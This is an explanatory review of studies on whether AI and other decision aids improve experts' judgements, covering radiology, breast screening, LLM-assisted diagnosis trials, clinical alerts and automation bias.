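| Own estimate | AI's estimate | Report predicted by the model | Right answer if the AI adds nothing new | Right answer if its evidence is independent |
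|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 5% | 32% | 40% | 12% |

The radiologist shifts her judgement modestly towards the AI's advice whether or not it contains new information. She therefore shifts too much when the AI's evidence duplicates her own and too little when it is new. No single change in how much she trusts the AI would correct both errors.

### How extra information can do harm

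Automation neglect alone would waste some of the AI's value but wouldn't make its advice harmful. A radiologist whose only mistake is to underweight the AI still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough.

Suppose she recommends follow-up whenever the risk is above one in three, which fits someone who considers a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, as the radiologists in the experiment typically did. Her own estimate for the second patient is 40%, so without the AI she would recommend follow-up. If the AI's evidence is independent, the risk is really 12% and follow-up is unnecessary. If she underweights the AI but still lowers her estimate to 31%, she makes the right decision. If she lowers it only to 36%, she recommends follow-up, as she would have without the AI. Underweighting can't move her across the threshold in the wrong direction, because whenever a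 partial move crosses it, the full move would too. The AI can still be wrong about a particular patient, but across many patients she does at least as well as she would have alone.

This guarantee holds only if d is exactly 1, meaning that seeing the AI's estimate doesn't change the weight she gives her own reading. With d at 0.88, seeing it also pulls her towards 50%. If her own estimate is 32% and the AI's equals the base rate, the AI appears to contribute nothing, but she reports 34% and recommends follow-up. Such cases should be uncommon because the estimated d is close to 1.

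Signal dependence neglect can do harm even when d is 1, because it can lead a radiologist to change an estimate she should keep. Suppose she estimates 30% and the AI estimates 50%, both based on the same scar. With b at 0.26 and d at 1, she reports about 38%, so she orders a follow-up that she would rightly have skipped without the AI's estimate.

Treating the AI's estimate as a separate piece of evidence can also move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a worrying shadow and puts the risk at 70%. When radiologists are that worried, the AI's estimate is usually about 60%, but for this patient it is 30%, which should reassure her. Yet 30% is above the 20% base rate, so as separate evidence it seems to support the diagnosis. Giving both sources full weight would take her up to 80%.

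This explains why the AI did harm when its estimates were uncertain. Specialists found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases, so an AI estimate of 30% or 50% looks like evidence of disease even though it reflects uncertainty. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, although they would have lowered them under the researchers' Bayesian benchmark.

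Agarwal and colleagues checked the explanation by sorting the readings into three groups according to what signal dependence neglect would do:

| Predicted effect of the AI | Share of readings | Observed change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Radiologist moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
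| Radiologist moves the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest. If automation neglect were the only bias, all three groups should show gains.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit the rival explanation that fear of being sued for a missed disease makes them let the AI raise their estimates but not lower them.

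The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for signal dependence neglect. The main estimates take the radiologists' probabilities at face value. When the researchers first adjusted those probabilities to match how often conditions were actually present, the weight on the AI's advice (b) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own judgement (d) fell to 0.64, so radiologists hardly favoured themselves over the AI. The version of the model in which they treated the AI as a separate source still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, although the pattern of gains and losses that it explains doesn't depend on the model.

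People make a similar mistake with human advice. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, but gain confidence from opinions that agree only because they were not independently chosen. A doctor who asks two colleagues from the same training programme may find their agreement more reassuring than it should be. Discounting and double-counting may also have different causes. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people under-responded to AI because they were overconfident in their own evidence.

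### Dividing the cases

If radiologists can't combine the AI's evidence with their own, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The assignment depended on the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time (about $10 per patient) and the cost of a missed diagnosis.

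For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Radiologists should handle more cases as that cost rises, but only 51% even when it is very high, and mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate division of cases leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

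A radiologist using the AI rarely does better than both the AI alone and the radiologist alone. When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's judgement, but the AI alone does better still. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist does better without it. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, and radiologists using the AI would decide the rest.

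These figures come from an experiment in which radiologists had little practice with the tool. Training might teach them to recognise when its evidence is new, which would make assistance more worthwhile. The calculation also covers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist reading a real X-ray must look for all of them. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment, but they might behave differently if they knew that the AI had already removed the easy ones. A current system would probably need a different division of cases between AI and radiologists from one based on a 2019 model.

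### Scores in college admissions

The radiologists knew they were in an experiment, and the AI answered the same question they did. By contrast, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested how an algorithm influenced real decisions when its score was only one part of the file. During the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective American university, officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the university was to admit the applicant, based on its past decisions.

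Because it would have been unethical to deliberately show officers a worse score for some applicants, the researchers built two models from the same kinds of information. One learned from one year of past applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. For 14,305 applicants, this meant that officers saw either the higher or the lower of two defensible scores.

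When officers saw the higher of the two scores, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, but this seems to be mainly because the officers and the models were responding to the same strengths. Someone who saw only that pattern might have concluded that officers were following the scores.

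The result rules out a large effect more convincingly than a modest one. Lee and colleagues can exclude an increase of more than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would mean a quarter more admissions. A yes-or-no outcome can also hide a change of opinion, since an officer who thinks slightly better of an applicant because of the score will usually still reject them when the university admits so few. The radiology experiment could detect smaller changes of opinion because radiologists reported probabilities.

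The university had also told officers to treat the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation. They may have ignored the score, or used it but disregarded small differences. The experiment can't show which, and there is no correct list of admissions to check their choices against. But the models used grades, essays and activities that the officers could also read. An officer who had already considered these had little reason to change their mind because of the score, and one who treated it as new evidence would have counted parts of the application twice.

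## When do decision aids improve expert decisions?

In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, the AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Other aids, including some without AI, have improved professionals' decisions.

### Checklists, reminders and alerts

A checklist reminds professionals of steps or possibilities they might otherwise forget. The World Health Organization publishes a well-known one for surgical teams. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses of this checklist, all of which linked it to fewer complications and deaths. But most of the underlying studies were observational, so hospitals that used the checklist may have been safer for other reasons. González Mariño rated confidence in the three meta-analyses as critically low.

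Checklists for diagnosis have a mixed record. Some list diseases that could explain a symptom. Others ask general questions, like the TWED checklist described in *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, which prompts doctors to ask what else could be wrong and whether they have enough evidence. Both kinds could plausibly help. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains that the diagnoses doctors consider determine what information they collect, so they may miss a disease they never thought of even when evidence for it turns up. But of the four checklist studies in the systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, three reported some benefit and one found no difference from usual care. In another study, *Diagnostic Errors*, postgraduate trainees did no better with a checklist than without one. Unlike a surgical checklist, where the team can carry out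 every step, a list of diseases helps only if it includes the right one and the doctor recognises it.

Computerised reminders and alerts use the patient's record, for example to warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service summarises a review of 108 studies in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*. The review found that most of these systems improved patients' care by a small to moderate amount, and that changes in patients' health were small.

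One reason for the modest results may be that clinicians often don't use the advice. Kouri and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians took up computerised decision support 34.2% of the time, Healthcare Economist reports. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. In the rest, a reader can't tell whether an aid failed because it gave poor advice or because clinicians didn't use it.

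The problem is clearest with prescribing alerts, which doctors often override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers an emergency department where doctors overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts (64%). They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. At a Saudi hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), doctors overrode 92% of drug interaction warnings.

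An override is not necessarily a mistake, and a doctor who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. The Saudi doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. If those reasons were honest, most of the overrides came from doctors who intended to act on the warning. But some doctors may have picked whichever reason let them close the window fastest.

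Many alerts also deserve to be overridden. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, researchers reviewed 382 alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. These were the types of alerts that doctors overrode most often, so the share may be higher among other types. A doctor who dismissed all 382 would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant ones. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, set out to review both how often doctors override alerts and whether they are right to.

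### Better than the person, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d, the measure used for anchoring.

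People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both can be true because a person who moves partway towards a more accurate adviser's answer improves, but remains less accurate than the adviser.

Who was better alone made a large difference. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both:

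| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough calculation shows why people struggled to add anything to the AI on the hotel reviews. If each question has two possible answers and people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, people and the AI would disagree on about 48 of every 100 reviews, and the AI would be right on about 33 of those. To beat the AI, people would have to choose correctly in more than 33 of the 48 disagreements, but their final accuracy of 69% implies they did so in about 29.

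With the birds, people and the AI would disagree on about 36 pictures in 100, and people would be right on about 22 of those. The final accuracy of 90% implies that people chose the correct answer for about 31 of these 36, so they must have recognised many of the cases in which only the AI was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

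Results varied widely around these averages, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In those tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In the few tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combination seemed to do slightly better (g = 0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Many participants were online workers or students, not experts.

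The experiments also date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they include few of the language models that doctors use now. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, so people will have more to gain from its advice but be less likely to improve on it.

Later syntheses cover newer systems but don't repeat this three-way comparison. *Telemedicine and artificial intelligence in family medicine practice* pooled three randomised trials and found that AI roughly doubled the odds of a correct decision. But the average is hard to interpret because the trials tested tasks as different as skin cancer detection and chest pain triage. A 2026 review by Chen and colleagues covered 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. Only 19 of the studies using real-world data were randomised trials, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in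 Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026).

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

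The AI, Transpara 1.7, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group therefore needed only one reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

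With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). The rate of false alarms did not increase, as 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result in both groups.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. Some were already visible on the mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did, since the plausible range ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Because that range includes no change, the 12% reduction they observed could be due to chance.

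Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, whether or not they would ever have caused harm. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Although both differences are uncertain, most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them sooner may have made them easier to treat, but some might never have made the woman ill. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for harmless cancers.

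The scores may have helped by directing radiologists' attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In Norwegian data, 87% of the cancers found at screening had the top score from this version of the AI. If 10% of mammograms get that score and 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, then about 4% of the top-scoring mammograms show cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Radiologists miss cancers partly because cancers are rare, and a radiologist who sees the top score knows that cancer is less rare among such mammograms. The AI's marks may also have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the new reading procedure together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

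The trial shows that a screening programme can find more cancers with less work. It does not show that radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI.

Programmes elsewhere have had similar results with different procedures. In Germany, a non-randomised study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. In November 2026, England launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026)).

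### Early trials of GPT-4

Unlike a mammography AI, which does one narrow task, a language model can comment on almost any case a doctor describes. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published the best-known early trial of whether this helps doctors. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other could use only the usual sources (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*).

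Physicians' median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible explanation is that the physicians had little practice in writing prompts and so got worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did.

A second trial asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage the patients in five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but they took about two minutes longer per case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring, so they don't establish that GPT-4 is more useful for treatment than for diagnosis.

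### Newer trials with written cases

Since then, researchers have paid more attention to how doctors use the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for 70 clinicians to work with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with them. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three cases of joint and immune disease. Students in the AI group first answered on their own, then entered the case into ChatGPT-4o with a standard prompt and answered again.

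Bentegeac and colleagues tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. The AI group saw suggestions that GPT-5 had prepared in advance, so nobody had to write a prompt. These trials and Goh's all measured how the AI did alone:

| Trial | Model | Comparison group | Outcome | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | Usual resources | Reasoning score | 76% | 74% | 92% |
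| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | Customised GPT-4 | Usual resources | Diagnostic score | 82% and 85% | 75% | 90% |
| Roemer and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o | Usual resources | First diagnosis correct | 77.5% | 32.4% | 71.6% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 | No other resources | Correct diagnosis in top three | 57.5% | 37.2% | 77.1% |

Sánchez concluded from Goh's trial alone that AI has not helped with open-ended diagnosis. That conclusion is out of date because the three newer trials all found an improvement. But in all the trials except the one with students, people using the AI still did worse than the AI alone.

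The students appeared to beat the AI because of a single case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT-4o usually mistook her condition for a childhood form of the disease. The model was right for only 6 of the 34 students, but 18 of the students gave the right final answer. On the other two cases combined, the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times. A trial with different cases could easily have favoured the model.

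In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but doctors corrected only 85 of those answers. Of the 69 first answers that were right, doctors changed only one to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so this figure doesn't show how well doctors resist bad advice.

The AI group's first answers were correct 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw the AI. This may be chance, or the doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Either way, the 20-point gap between the AI group's final answers and the other group's answers is a fairer measure of the benefit than the AI group's 32-point rise from first to final answers.

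### Real records and simulated patients

Written cases leave out much of the difficulty of real medicine, because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the test results of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists made two assessments of each patient between them, one with the help of AMIE, a medical AI system that Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one without. Three heart specialists then compared the assessments without knowing which had been made with AI.

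The specialists preferred the assessments made with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and those made without it in 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. The gains were clearest in the plans for treatment and further tests, while the diagnoses were about equally good with and without AMIE. Longer and more thorough answers may have impressed the specialists, but that would not easily explain the fall in errors. The assessments did not affect the patients' care, so the trial can't show whether using AMIE would have improved anyone's health.

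*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an aid that works during the conversation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients run by a version of GPT-4o. In about half the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

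The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with it and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The comparison favored the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up, as they could in a real clinic. At least one author was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

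### A language model in routine care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model improved the health of real patients. The trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use an assistant based on GPT-4o. It checked the patient's record as the officer filled it in, and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one. The other officers used the same record system without the assistant.

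The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

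The trial found no clear benefit but did not rule out a modest one. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. When 98% of patients do well anyway, even much better decisions can prevent only a few failures.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher. But officers could copy the assistant's text into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The assistant did not clearly change how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

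The officers also left much of the advice unused. The reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases. Doctors are often right to override drug alerts, because many of those alerts are irrelevant, but most of the red alerts in these clinics were sound.

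### What makes the difference

Professionals gain most from an aid that is much more accurate than they are. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, help from a language model raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no clear gain, probably because they had less room to improve.

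An accurate aid is of little use if it only repeats what the professional already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors with different levels of experience saw possible diagnoses suggested by a model. The less experienced doctors had done worse on their own, but the groups did not differ significantly after seeing the suggestions. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the disease names alone, presumably because doctors who had not thought of a rare disease could recognise it once they saw its name. The study had only seven doctors at each level and five cases, so it could have missed smaller differences.

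The professional can also have information that the aid lacks. AMIE had two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping, but not their dates, and concluded that they contradicted each other, so one must be wrong. The cardiologist saw from the patient's chart that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

Advice is more useful if the professional can check it quickly. During a colonoscopy, an AI can mark a possible growth on the live video, and the doctor can immediately look at that spot. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the AI's help, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people developed cancer. A doctor can't confirm a rare kidney disease just by looking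 again, which may be one reason doctors rejected so many of GPT-5's correct diagnoses.

An aid's advice can be easier to check when users can question it. When AMIE reported a heart abnormality that was not in the patient's test results, a cardiologist asked about it and AMIE withdrew the claim. In the rheumatology trial, two students had already diagnosed the 20-year-old woman correctly when ChatGPT suggested the childhood disease. They asked it about the age limit for that disease and kept their own diagnosis.

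The aid also has to fit into the working day. Kouri and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to use decision support if its developers had checked that the necessary patient data were available and reliable, and had dealt with other obstacles to the intended change. A reminder to order a test won't help if the clinic can't do the test. Training may matter too. Qazi and colleagues (2026) found that doctors in a lower-middle-income country who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. The gain was much larger than in Goh's trial, but the cases and doctors were also different, so the course may not be the reason.

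## When does advice lead experts into error?

The decision aids that helped experts most were right most of the time. But every aid is sometimes wrong, and an expert who relies on one can make mistakes they would not have made alone. The usual name for this problem is automation bias, meaning the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* traces the term to a 1996 chapter by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Agarwal and colleagues used it more narrowly in their model of radiologists.

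### From the cockpit to the clinic

Airliners have systems that monitor the engines and warn the crew of problems. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues put professional pilots in a flight simulator and made these systems fail. In one case a warning indicated an engine fire, although the engine's instruments showed nothing unusual. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and some later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. In a related experiment, students did a simplified flying task with or without a computer that watched the gauges for them. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students using it missed the problem more often than students working without it.

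The pilots made errors of commission (acting on wrong advice), while the students made errors of omission (missing something because the aid did not flag it). Omission errors are harder to guard against because there is no advice to question.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, linked both errors to complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. They argued that a busy person attends to whatever seems most likely to need it, and that each time the aid is right, checking it seems less worthwhile. If the aid then misses a problem, nothing prompts the person to look for it. If the aid gives wrong advice, the person may not look at the evidence against it, or may look without taking it in, like the radiologists whose eyes rested on the gorilla. Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors in experts as well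 as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

It is sensible to check a reliable aid somewhat less often, so a person who does this isn't necessarily complacent. If a check takes one minute and the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, finding each error takes 100 minutes on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, finding each error takes almost 17 hours. Whether that is too long depends on how much harm an error does.

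### Missing what the aid did not flag

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. For these cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

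The readers' eyes also paused on these mammograms less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. This fits the attention account, but a drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Some may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it, the opposite of what automation bias would cause. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a false finding on their own and two did with the AI. The AI had marked three spots, but with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers who were already worried may have found such low scores reassuring.

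The mix of cases makes the fall in sensitivity hard to interpret. The AI flagged nothing in 20 of the 60 mammograms, and 14 of those 20 women had cancer. In real screening, nearly all the women in whom an AI finds nothing are healthy. A reader who is reassured when the AI flags nothing is therefore usually right in real screening, but was usually wrong in this experiment. The results are good evidence that the absence of a flag influences readers, but weaker evidence that it influences them too much. All the readers also worked without the AI first, so the AI was not the only difference between the two rounds.

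Another eye-tracking study suggests how the same shift of attention can help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. The 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with the AI in about the same time, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Looking longer at marked areas helps when the cancer is there, but when the AI has marked the wrong place, or nothing, the radiologist has less attention left for the area with the cancer.

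### Acting on wrong advice

To study errors of commission, researchers deliberately mix wrong advice with correct advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10, which established the AI's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

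| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists' results are about what we would expect if they accepted four in five suggestions, whether right or wrong. Very experienced radiologists were better at spotting wrong suggestions, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

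The study did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reports, so the gap between the columns does not measure the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone. Right advice then raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right 75% of the time, the gain was only 5 points and the loss was 55.

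*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and the AI gave false findings on some of the scans. On those scans, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The groups were tiny, but the pattern matches that of the mammography experiment.

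Training in how to use AI does not fully protect experts from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half the doctors had access to unaltered suggestions. For the others, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

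According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. For those given flawed advice, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. If the errors didn't affect the three cases that had none, the second group must have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors. So the flawed advice often misled these doctors, but they still reached the right diagnosis more often than not. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped.

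In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary trust in an adviser who seems competent. A researcher quoted by Columbia DBMI also says that people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before thinking for themselves, and that explanations shown first had an especially strong effect on doctors.

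### Holding on to wrong advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that advice is wrong when patients don't respond as predicted. In the study, 105 people who said they were physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. Labels supposedly from an AI identified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the participant immediately saw whether the patient had recovered.

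The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. Their general attitude to AI had no detectable effect on whom they treated, and neither did how reliable they thought this AI was.

The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the error. With those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered and 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got an effective drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare recovery in the two groups among only the patients who had received the drug.

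This can't explain the second experiment, in which 118 other physicians used a drug that did nothing. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They saw about twice as many treated patients recover in the first group (roughly 16 against 8), and physicians who used the drug more tended to rate it higher.

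Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and may have assumed that somebody had already validated the AI. They also had little evidence against the labels. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, recovery rates can easily differ by 20 points by chance, so seeing similar rates would not rule out a modest real difference.

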